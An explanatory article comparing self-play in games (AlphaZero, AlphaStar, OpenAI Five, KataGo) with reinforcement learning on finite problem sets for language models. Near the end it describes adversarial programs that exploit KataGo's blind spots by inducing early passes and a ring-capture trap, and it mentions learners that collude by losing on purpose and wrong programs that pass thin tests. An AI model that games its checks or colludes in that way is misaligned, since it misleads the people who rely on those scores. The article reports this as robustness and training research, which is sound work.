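# Self-play in games and finite problem supplies in reasoning training

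## How games and reasoning tasks supply a learner with practice

Self-play trains a program against a copy or earlier version of itself, or on tasks that such a copy writes. Its best-known successes are in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing only itself, with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now practise mathematics and programming in a partly similar way: the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Self-play produces new positions for as long as it runs, but the problems given to language models usually come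 from a fixed set that people collected beforehand, which a model can exhaust.

Self-play and reasoning training are both forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the program that acts) tries things, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to collect more reward. For example, a program can learn noughts and crosses without being shown the right moves, receiving only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Learning changes the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a chess position, a policy might give 60% to a knight move and spread the rest over the other legal moves.

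Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this vocabulary to language models by treating the prompt as the situation and the generated response as the action. A model given the prompt "17 × 24" might write a response ending in 408 seven times in ten and something else the other three, and those frequencies are its policy for that prompt. Liu and colleagues add that many training methods for language models treat prompts as independent of one another. A language model's answer to one stored problem does not affect which problem comes next, whereas a chess player's move changes the next position the player faces.

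### The game loop

The network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, are random at the start, so its play is random too. The network chooses the moves for both sides of a game, and the rules determine who won. A training step then adjusts the parameters based on the result. The adjusted network plays both sides of the next games, so its opponent improves whenever the network does. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, an account of AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, point out that the quality of the games also rises with each round, so a better player gets better material to learn from.

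Self-play gives the learner a curriculum, which is the order and difficulty of the tasks it meets during training. A school follows a curriculum when it teaches addition before fractions. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, attributes much of the speed of self-play to its curriculum. The first opponent is as weak as the learner and makes moves that are easy to answer, and harder positions appear only once the network has trained on the easier ones. A learner that starts on a mixed set of expert games has to go from beginner to master without these intermediate steps.

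*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) makes the same observation about simulated bodies that wrestle and kick balls. It notes that an opponent of comparable strength sets an agent the right challenge, however weak or strong the agent is. Two identical players who take turns going first can each expect half the points, whether they are beginners or champions, so winning never becomes automatic or out of reach.

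The self-play loop has weak points even in games. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one but the players cycle without improving. Competition also depends on the environment. *Neural MMO* (2019), on a large simulated world with many competing agents, describes competition as a "curriculum magnifier" rather than a curriculum in itself, because it brings out the complexity that an environment allows and so adds little in a simple one.

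### The reasoning loop

The other kind of practice is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models. The model receives a reward only when a program, called the verifier, confirms that its response is correct. For a school arithmetic problem, the verifier need only compare the last number in the response with the stored answer. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a problem, from the first word to the final answer. (In older writing on Go, a rollout is a fast random game that a program plays to judge a position, and Silver and Hassabis use the word in that sense.) The solve rate is the share of a model's rollouts on a problem that the verifier accepts, so four accepted out of sixteen is a solve rate of 25%.

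The Chinese company DeepSeek published its settings for one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In each training step, the program draws 32 questions from the set, and the model writes 16 responses to each, 512 in all. On a mathematics question, the verifier checks the final answer, which the model has to give in a fixed format, such as inside a box. On a programming question, it runs the model's code against test cases. The model also earns a separate reward for the layout of its response. The algorithm then compares each response's reward with the average for the same question and shifts the policy towards the responses that scored above it.

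DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps, which its report equates to 1.6 passes through the data. The run drew 332,800 questions, counting repeats, which implies a set of about 208,000. Smaller sets are reused more. The Tülu team had 29,946 prompts with verifiers, of which 7,473 were grade-school word problems, 7,500 were competition mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can check. In some of its experiments, the team went through the word problems about 13 times.

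Scoring works much the same way in both loops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a game's win or loss alongside unit tests and proof checkers as outcomes that a program can verify. Both kinds of scoring can err; for example, a wrong program can pass a thin set of tests. The loops differ in that updating the agent in a game also updates the opponent it faces next, while updating the model in reasoning training leaves the stored problems unchanged.

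Researchers have tried to give language models something closer to an opponent by using two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them and is meant to improve. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave both roles to a single model. For example, the proposer may write a short Python program and an input for it, and the solver then has to predict the output. Running the program shows whether the prediction is right. This also counts as self-play because a copy of the learner writes the tasks, though there is no match to win or lose.

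The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that self-play "works remarkably well" where a programmatic verifier exists, but the need for a verifier is a major restriction. *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022), an early attempt at self-play on programming puzzles, had already pointed out that Go has a clear winning condition, whereas in programming someone must first decide how to specify a problem. A proposer needs both a question and a reliable way to check answers.

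### Number, difficulty and adaptiveness

People who call self-play an endless source of practice may mean that it contains a great many distinct tasks, that its hardest tasks are very hard, or that its difficulty adjusts to the learner. Self-play in Go has all three properties, so they are easy to confuse. Other sources of practice have only one of them.

Leibo and colleagues consider a 19 × 19 Go board with the second player removed. The task is to surround as much territory as possible with black stones, and the best solution is to line the edge of the board. The board has 361 points, each empty or black, which allows more than 10^108 arrangements, but a learner that has found this solution has nothing left to find. Adding an opponent who places a white stone after each black one turns the task into Go. A lone learner can get no cleverer than its environments allow, so someone has to keep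 building new ones. Leibo and colleagues call this engineering burden "the problem problem".

Arithmetic also offers a very large supply of problems, and a few lines of code can write them and check the answers. There are 9 × 10^(n−1) numbers with n digits, so the template "multiply these two n-digit numbers" yields (9 × 10^(n−1))² problems. At three digits that is 810,000, about four times DeepSeek's whole set. At ten digits it is 8.1 × 10^19, far more than any human-written collection contains.

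How much the template teaches is another matter. Suppose, for illustration, that long multiplication takes n² products of single digits, that a model gets each of these right 999 times in 1,000, and that nothing else goes wrong. Its solve rate is then 0.999 to the power n²:

| Digits in each number | Single-digit products | Solve rate | Problems on which 16 rollouts give mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
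| 3 | 9 | 99.1% | about 13% |
| 20 | 400 | 67% | over 99% |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | under 0.1% |

A model learns mainly from problems that it solves on some rollouts and fails on others. If every rollout on a problem earns the same reward, a method that learns by comparing rollouts gets no signal, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) explains. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a small language model, likewise finds that there is little to learn from a problem that every rollout solves or that none does. The model could therefore work through all 810,000 three-digit problems and gain very little from most of them. At a hundred digits, it would gain almost nothing, however many problems it tried.

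The range of useful problem lengths also shifts as the model improves. If the error rate per digit product falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the solve rate on 20-digit problems rises to 99.6%, and they become too easy to be useful, like the three-digit ones. A program could fix this by raising n to keep pace with the model. The template would then supply unlimited problems of suitable difficulty, but the practice would still be narrow. A hundred-digit product takes more steps than a twenty-digit one but requires no new idea, so the model would be practicing the same procedure accurately for longer. In Go, by contrast, a stronger opponent can produce positions in which the old plan fails.

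Adaptiveness can also come without new tasks. Trainers who know how often a model solves each stored problem can pick only the ones it sometimes solves, and the ZAYA1 team treats this choice of difficulty as part of the learning algorithm. Selecting problems this way gets more out of a set, but it cannot supply a problem harder than the hardest one in the set, and it leaves trainers with fewer problems to choose from as the model improves. Number, difficulty and adaptiveness can each run short separately, and fixing one shortage may not fix the others.

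### The strong and the weak form of the question

The worry about stored problems comes in two versions that need different evidence. The strong version is that a finite supply of problems written by people caps reasoning near the human level. The argument is roughly that a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and that the hardest problems are about as hard as people can manage, because people wrote them and, in most sets, the answers. A model that solves them all would then have no further source of reward.

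Zhao and colleagues suggest that if AI surpasses human intelligence, tasks from humans "may offer limited learning potential for a superintelligent system". *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) argues that human-provided queries already limit models' intellectual abilities, through their complexity as well as their limited quantity. The 2022 work on programming puzzles, drawing a comparison with AlphaZero at Go, suggested that self-play might one day be necessary for models to write better code than humans.

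Several steps in that argument are open to dispute. A person can pose a problem without being able to solve it, and some verifiers need no stored answer. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it. "The human level" is also vague, since the best person in each field is far above the typical problem writer, and nobody is the best in every field. The argument also assumes that a model can learn nothing more from a problem it has solved. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) rejects this assumption, arguing that a model's remaining failures on such problems are still informative, though hard to reach.

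The weak version is that a finite supply makes further progress take more work, and it makes no claim about a ceiling. As models improve, a growing share of any problem set becomes too easy. Replacements have to be harder, so fewer people can write them and each one takes longer. The failure-prefix paper starts from the premise that collecting unsaturated problems by hand only becomes more difficult and expensive over time. Zhao and colleagues share this premise and fear that building large, high-quality sets may soon become unsustainable.

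The weak version could be true and the strong one false if laboratories paid more for each useful problem every year but models kept improving. Researchers could test the weak version by looking at problem prices and how quickly models exhaust new problem sets. To support the strong version, they would need to find a case in which more money, more problem writers and better checkers all fail to move a model beyond what people can do.

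## AlphaZero: an opponent that is always equally strong

In Go, chess and shogi, programs surpassed the best human players without training on human games. A similar method had been used earlier for backgammon, a race game in which two players roll dice to move their pieces. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that learned the game by playing both sides. The network scored every position a legal move could lead to, and the program made the move with the best score. After each move, a training rule adjusted the previous score towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last score towards the actual result.

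The network began with random parameters, and its early games often ran for hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human play. After 200,000 games it matched Neurogammon, a program Tesauro had trained on expert games. He then added features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, so the strongest versions of TD-Gammon used some human knowledge. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point, and leading players changed some of their opening moves after studying the program's analysis.

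Tesauro gave the dice part of the credit. They force the learner into positions it would not have chosen. Without chance, a program may keep playing the same few kinds of game and settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Go has no dice, so Go programs needed another source of variety.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns from a game

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no expert games or hand-designed features. Its network takes a board position and returns a policy, p, and a value, v. The policy gives a probability for each move. The value estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

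The program does not simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. For each move, the search tree stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions that the search has reached through that move. Each simulation walks down the tree and always takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

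U = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + N)

and c is a constant. U is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates Q for every move along the path. Early simulations therefore follow the network's first guess, and later ones concentrate on the moves that turned out well. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, and AlphaZero ran 800 during training.

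The visit counts then become a new set of move probabilities, π. Suppose there are three legal moves and the network gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. If the 800 simulations visit them 160, 560 and 80 times, π is 20%, 70% and 10%, and the program will usually play the second move. Looking ahead has corrected the first guess. The correction is large in practice. The finished AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.)

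When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term measures how far the value output was from the actual result. The middle term is smallest when the policy output equals the search probabilities. The last term, with a different constant c, keeps the parameters small. In the example, if v was 0.1 and the player won, the value term is 0.9² = 0.81. The policy term is 1.14 and would fall to 0.80 if the network learned to give 20%, 70% and 10% by itself. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search provides better targets.

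Each position in an AlphaZero game provides two training signals, one from the game's final result and one from the search, whereas a rollout in reasoning training usually gets only one judgment, on the whole response.

Two devices do the work of the dice. At the root of each search, the program replaces the network's probabilities with

P = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × η

where η is a random set of shares that add up to 1. In Go the random shares fall mostly on a handful of moves, and on different ones each time. A move that the network rates at almost zero can thus start with several per cent and receive some visits. If it is a bad move, its Q stays low and the search drops it. AlphaZero scales the noise to the typical number of legal moves, with a setting of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. AlphaGo Zero also chose its first 30 moves at random in proportion to the visit counts, and only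 afterwards always played the most visited move.

### The training runs

In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network could generate training games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues presented in December 2017, dropped this test and always used the latest parameters. It also stopped exploiting the symmetry of Go, where, unlike in chess or shogi, rotating or mirroring the board gives an equivalent position. Finally, it counted a draw as 0, because chess and shogi can end without a winner.

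| Run | Self-play games | Training steps | Positions per step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 700,000 | 2,048 | about 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 3.1 million | 2,048 | about 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 figures) | 21 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 34 hours |
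| AlphaZero, Go (2018 figures) | 140 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 13 days |

The two rows for Go differ because DeepMind published two sets of figures. In a post to a computer Go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) noted the change and asked whether it was a misprint. It was probably a new run. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, after 74,000 steps and 30 hours, whereas the 2017 figures were 165,000 steps and 8 hours. Fewer steps and more hours are consistent with a run that played about 200 games per training step instead of 30. DeepMind (2018) also gives 13 days in its own account of the work.

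AlphaZero's training times were short because it generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Nine hours of chess training comes to 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip.

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This comparison supports their warning that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems that learn from it. It is weaker evidence about human-written problems in reasoning training, because there the model searches for its own answers and learns from those the verifier accepts, rather than imitating anyone else's.

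### Why the opponent stays matched

The claim that self-play always provides an equal opponent follows from a short calculation. Let one policy play both sides, and let W, D and L be the probabilities that the player who moves first wins, draws or loses. Call the two copies A and B, and let each go first in half the games. A then wins with probability

½W + ½L = (1 − D) ÷ 2

and loses with the same probability. The strength of the policy does not appear in the formula, so beginners and champions alike win half of their decisive games. The solve rate on a stored problem behaves differently, since it climbs towards 100% as the model improves.

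However, an even score is not quite enough for learning. The outcome must also be uncertain once play begins. If the first player won every game, each copy would still win half of them, but the results would be uninformative because they could be predicted from who went first. Go compensates White for moving second with extra points. Chess has no such compensation, and colour matters a good deal. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games with White and 3 of its 50 with Black.

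The outcome of a backgammon game stays uncertain for a long time. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) estimated the chance of winning from positions throughout their program's games. While the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance mostly stayed between about 15% and 85%. Nearly every move could therefore change the result, and the learner could find out whether it was good.

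Pollack and Blair also directly tested the effect of a matched opponent. Their crude learning method made small random changes to a network's 3,980 parameters and shifted the network slightly towards a changed version that did better. In some runs the network practised against a fixed opponent, taken from an early, middle or late stage of a previous run, and in others it practised against itself.

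Against the weak opponent, learning was fast while the chance of winning was around 50% and slowed as wins became routine. Against the strong opponent, it started very slowly and sped up as the chance of winning rose towards 50%. Self-play did better than training against any of the fixed opponents. The experiment is small, with four runs for each condition, and its players stayed well below expert level. But it used no sophisticated learning algorithm, which makes the effect of the opponent easier to isolate. In reasoning training, too, models learn most from problems they solve on some attempts and fail on others.

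### Why positions do not run out

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172 according to MathWorld. Most of these break the rule that every connected group of stones must touch an empty point. About 2.08 × 10^170 positions are legal. The exact number has been available since January 2016, and the page *John Tromp* on the Chess Programming Wiki lists all 171 digits.

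AlphaGo Zero's longest run consisted of 29 million games of at most 722 moves each. Those games contained at most 2.1 × 10^10 positions, about one in 10^160 of all legal Go positions, and no conceivable amount of computing would exhaust the rest.

A large number of games would not help much if they were all alike, as the previous section showed with a single player on an empty board. In self-play, the kinds of positions change as the player changes. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero's games were mostly greedy attempts to capture stones. By 19 hours they involved territory and the survival of whole groups, and by 70 hours they had several battles across the board at once. The corner sequence it played most often at 10 hours was weak, a later favourite was common among human professionals, and it eventually preferred a previously unknown variation.

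To keep up with these changes, each training step draws positions only from the latest 500,000 games. Unlike a fixed problem set, the training data therefore turns over about ten times in a run of 4.9 million games.

### Optimal play and draws

If the opponent always improves and the positions never run out, only perfect play should stop the learner from improving. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, so z is always 0 and a value output of 0 is always right. Every sensible move leads to the same value Q, so the search chooses between them using only the bonus U. The visits then follow the network's probabilities, and π is close to p, which leaves nothing for either part of the loss to correct.

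Larger games have this limit as well. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody has solved chess, but players have long believed that it is a draw too. Self-play in these games is therefore finite in one sense, because it stops being useful once play is perfect. That limit does not depend on how well people play.

In practice a program runs into other limits long before this one. Silver and colleagues trained networks of different designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. Since the games were the same, the weaker players were limited by their networks, not their practice. Coverage is another limit, because a program can only correct mistakes that its own games expose.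 Even very strong Go programs have had flaws that self-play did not reveal.

Chess is also the game where frequent draws begin to show play approaching perfection. In the 100-game match of 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, lost none and drew 72. Silver and colleagues also had the two programs play 100 games from each of twelve popular human openings, and 886 of those 1,200 games were draws. In the 1,000-game match they reported in 2018, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 (84%). The hardware and settings had also changed, so the rise from 72% cannot be attributed to longer thinking alone.

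A drawn game is not worthless as a signal. Information theory measures the information in a result in bits, and a fair coin toss gives one bit. If the decisive games split evenly, the amount depends on the share of draws as follows:

| Share of draws | Information per game |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bit |
| 72% | 1.14 bits |
| 84% | 0.79 bits |
| 98% | 0.16 bits |

At a 72% draw rate, a game is still slightly more informative than a coin toss because it has three possible results. Above about 77%, it is less informative. At 98%, it takes the results of about six games to provide as much information as one coin toss. Draws also make progress harder to measure because they compress Elo differences between the strongest players. In these matches, two different programs played each other, and each tried to play its best move. Training games include noise and random move choices, so they probably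 have more decisive results.

Unbalanced starting positions can bring back decisive games. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament for chess programs, uses prescribed openings. When AlphaZero and Stockfish played from the 2016 set, both programs evaluated many of the positions as unbalanced, and both lost more games than they did from the normal starting position. Results also varied by opening in the 2017 matches, where games that began with the French Defence produced 57 draws in 100, while one line of the Sicilian Defence produced 85. Playing each opening twice, with the colours swapped, keeps the contest fair. Unbalanced openings help only while the players are imperfect, because with perfect play on both sides each of these openings also has a single fixed result.

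### What the method requires

Silver and colleagues describe their approach to Go as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information. The training loop also requires exact rules, a simulator that needs little compute, and symmetry between the players.

The rules have to be exact because the program uses them constantly to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and score the end. Human scoring in Go is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a scoring rule that can evaluate any board. The program also needs a rule that ends every game. Tesauro pointed out that random players in a game without dice might repeat moves forever and never receive a result. Lean provides similarly exact rules for mathematics, which is why DeepMind could model AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, on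 AlphaZero.

The simulator must be fast because training takes millions of games. AlphaZero spent about 40 milliseconds on each chess move during training, including all 800 simulations. Tesauro noted early on that board games have an advantage over most real-world problems because a program can generate as much experience as it needs. A program that learns to trade shares, by contrast, may have only a fixed amount of historical data. A stored set of mathematics problems is limited in the same way.

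The opponent is equally strong because self-play is symmetric, as the calculation above shows. That symmetry is lost when the two roles differ, for example when one model writes problems and another solves them. The two models can then improve at different speeds, and nothing keeps the solver's success rate near one half.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a copy has no reason to go easy on its opponent. When both players can benefit from the same result, they may cooperate to avoid learning. Pollack and Blair call such outcomes "mediocre stable states" and give the example of two players who take turns losing on purpose. They compare this with a teacher who sets easy questions and a student who gives good evaluations in return. In games such as chess, a learner could also avoid correction by aiming for draws. They hypothesise that backgammon resists such outcomes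 because it has no draws, the dice keep the play varied, and a few bad early moves rarely give the opponent an easy win.

Full information means that both players see the whole position, as they do in Go and in backgammon, where both can see the dice. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric and zero-sum but lacks full information, because each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Self-play in that game can cycle through the same strategies. The video game StarCraft II hides most of the map from each player, and DeepMind trained its program for that game against a league of opponents.

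## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and KataGo: where playing oneself was not enough

A program that trains only against the latest version of itself has a single opponent to beat. In chess, a player that beats the newest version usually beats the older ones too, but this may not hold in other games. Even in Go, some of the strongest self-taught programs lose to opponents that an amateur can defeat.

### Cycling

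An agent learning rock-paper-scissors might favour one move, playing it 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Each new version favours the move that does best against the version before it. If the first version favours rock, the second favours paper. The second beats the first in 66% of rounds, loses 17% and draws 17%. With a draw counted as half a win, it scores 74.5%, a lead of about 186 Elo points.

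The third version favours scissors and gains another 186 points over the second, and the fourth gains 186 over the third. A rating based only on matches between neighbouring versions has risen by about 560 points, but the fourth version favours rock and is identical to the first. Averaged over the three kinds of player, every version scores exactly 50%.

Games of this kind are non-transitive. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a transitive game as one in which, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on transitivity, because it treats a win over the agent's latest version as progress against all earlier ones.

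According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as Go. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Self-play has no such guarantee in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

One remedy is to practise against all past versions instead of only the latest, a method called fictitious self-play. Once the pool contains equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, no move beats it on average, so the agent gains nothing by switching. But with this method the agent spends many games on old versions it already beats almost every time.

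### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game.

AlphaStar first learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people from the top 22% of the rankings, then trained further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This training alone put it above 84% of ranked human players.

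DeepMind used human games because random exploration would almost never discover a complete strategy. An agent that fights well with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, and using aircraft well takes thousands of correct steps. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind also penalized agents for moving away from the policy trained on human games, and sometimes rewarded them for following the opening of a recorded game. In a simplified test on one map, AlphaStar's rating was 1,540 with all these uses of human data and 149 without any, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" bot.

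Reinforcement learning then took place in a league of twelve agents, four for each of the game's three races (the factions that players choose from). The league had three types of agent:

- The three main agents were the players that DeepMind wanted to improve. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters.
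- The three main exploiters trained to beat the main agents. When an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its human-trained parameters, so that it could find a different weakness.
- The six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

The league favoured difficult past opponents. An agent that beat a past player with probability x met that player with a frequency proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive constant. For example, if p is 1 and the agent beats three past players 95%, 70% and 40% of the time, its games against them are split 5%, 32% and 63%. Main exploiters that were losing badly used x(1 − x) instead, which is largest for opponents they beat half the time. Choosing problems by solve rate in reasoning training follows the same logic.

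Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents, using only main agents on one map. They measured strength by Elo rating, and they measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Practice opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | about 70% |
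| Past versions, mostly the hard ones | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Half latest self, half hard past versions | 1,540 | about 70% |

Pure self-play produced an almost equally strong player, but it typically lost more than half its games to some earlier version of itself. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The test opponents included early exploiters from the full league, so the test probably favoured agents that had trained with exploiters. Rock-paper-scissors cycles remained common in the full league. Among its Protoss players (one of the game's races), the researchers counted about 3 million cycles that involved an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone.

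After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's official online ladder. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five's past selves and randomised games

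Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's bases. Much of the map is hidden, as in StarCraft II. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program from OpenAI that learned the game without recordings of human games.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle most opponents because a few strategies are enough to beat its immediate predecessor. Each old version had a score that determined how often it appeared, and the score fell whenever the current agent beat it. Old versions therefore soon dropped out of use when the agent was improving quickly, while many remained useful opponents when progress slowed.

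OpenAI also randomised the game itself. Heroes started with varying amounts of gold, armour, speed and experience, and the line-ups and equipment changed from game to game. Early agents could not defeat Roshan, a powerful creature that waits at a fixed place on the map, and would have learned never to approach it. The team therefore set its health at random between zero and the full value, so that it was sometimes weak enough to kill and the agents could learn that it could be killed.

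The agents also developed a habit of moving as a group of five along one of the map's three lanes, giving up the resources in the other two. The team responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving, but a later comparison found little benefit from this. Training runs were too expensive for Berner and colleagues to test every detail separately, so it is hard to say how much each of the other randomisations contributed.

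OpenAI Five's training run lasted ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or roughly 6.7 × 10^22 calculations. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in a match limited to 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

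### KataGo and the ring of stones

StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide information from players, so self-play was never theoretically guaranteed to converge there. Go meets the conditions of the convergence result, but the proofs are about idealised learners that do not have to generalise from a small sample of positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

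The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After a simple rule against early passing was added, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the protected program. This one gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

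The second attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits per move (simulated continuations, as in AlphaZero's search), KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the attacker still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. At 10 million visits per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games against the version of KataGo without the passing rule. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

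Human amateurs beat this attacker easily. Professionals beat amateurs and KataGo beats professionals, so the four form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier research had suggested that such cycles fade as players of games like Go become stronger. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, so the method did not depend on an obscure sequence of moves.

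KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The project's page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for longer, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. The table gives the win rate of the retrained attackers.

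| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 network | 47% | 4,096 |
| More training of the same kind, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Positions from newer attacks added, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker of the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In the nine-round experiment, the defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each attacker it faced in training. But the program had to learn each variation separately, whereas people can barely tell one ring from the next and can defend against all of them about equally well.

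The last experiment tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might judge large groups badly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and found the same weakness. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, but they cannot rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

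### What a rating leaves out

Self-play teaches a network about the positions its players reach. If both copies of KataGo wrongly evaluate a ring-shaped group as safe, neither tries to capture it, and the game ends without exposing the mistake.

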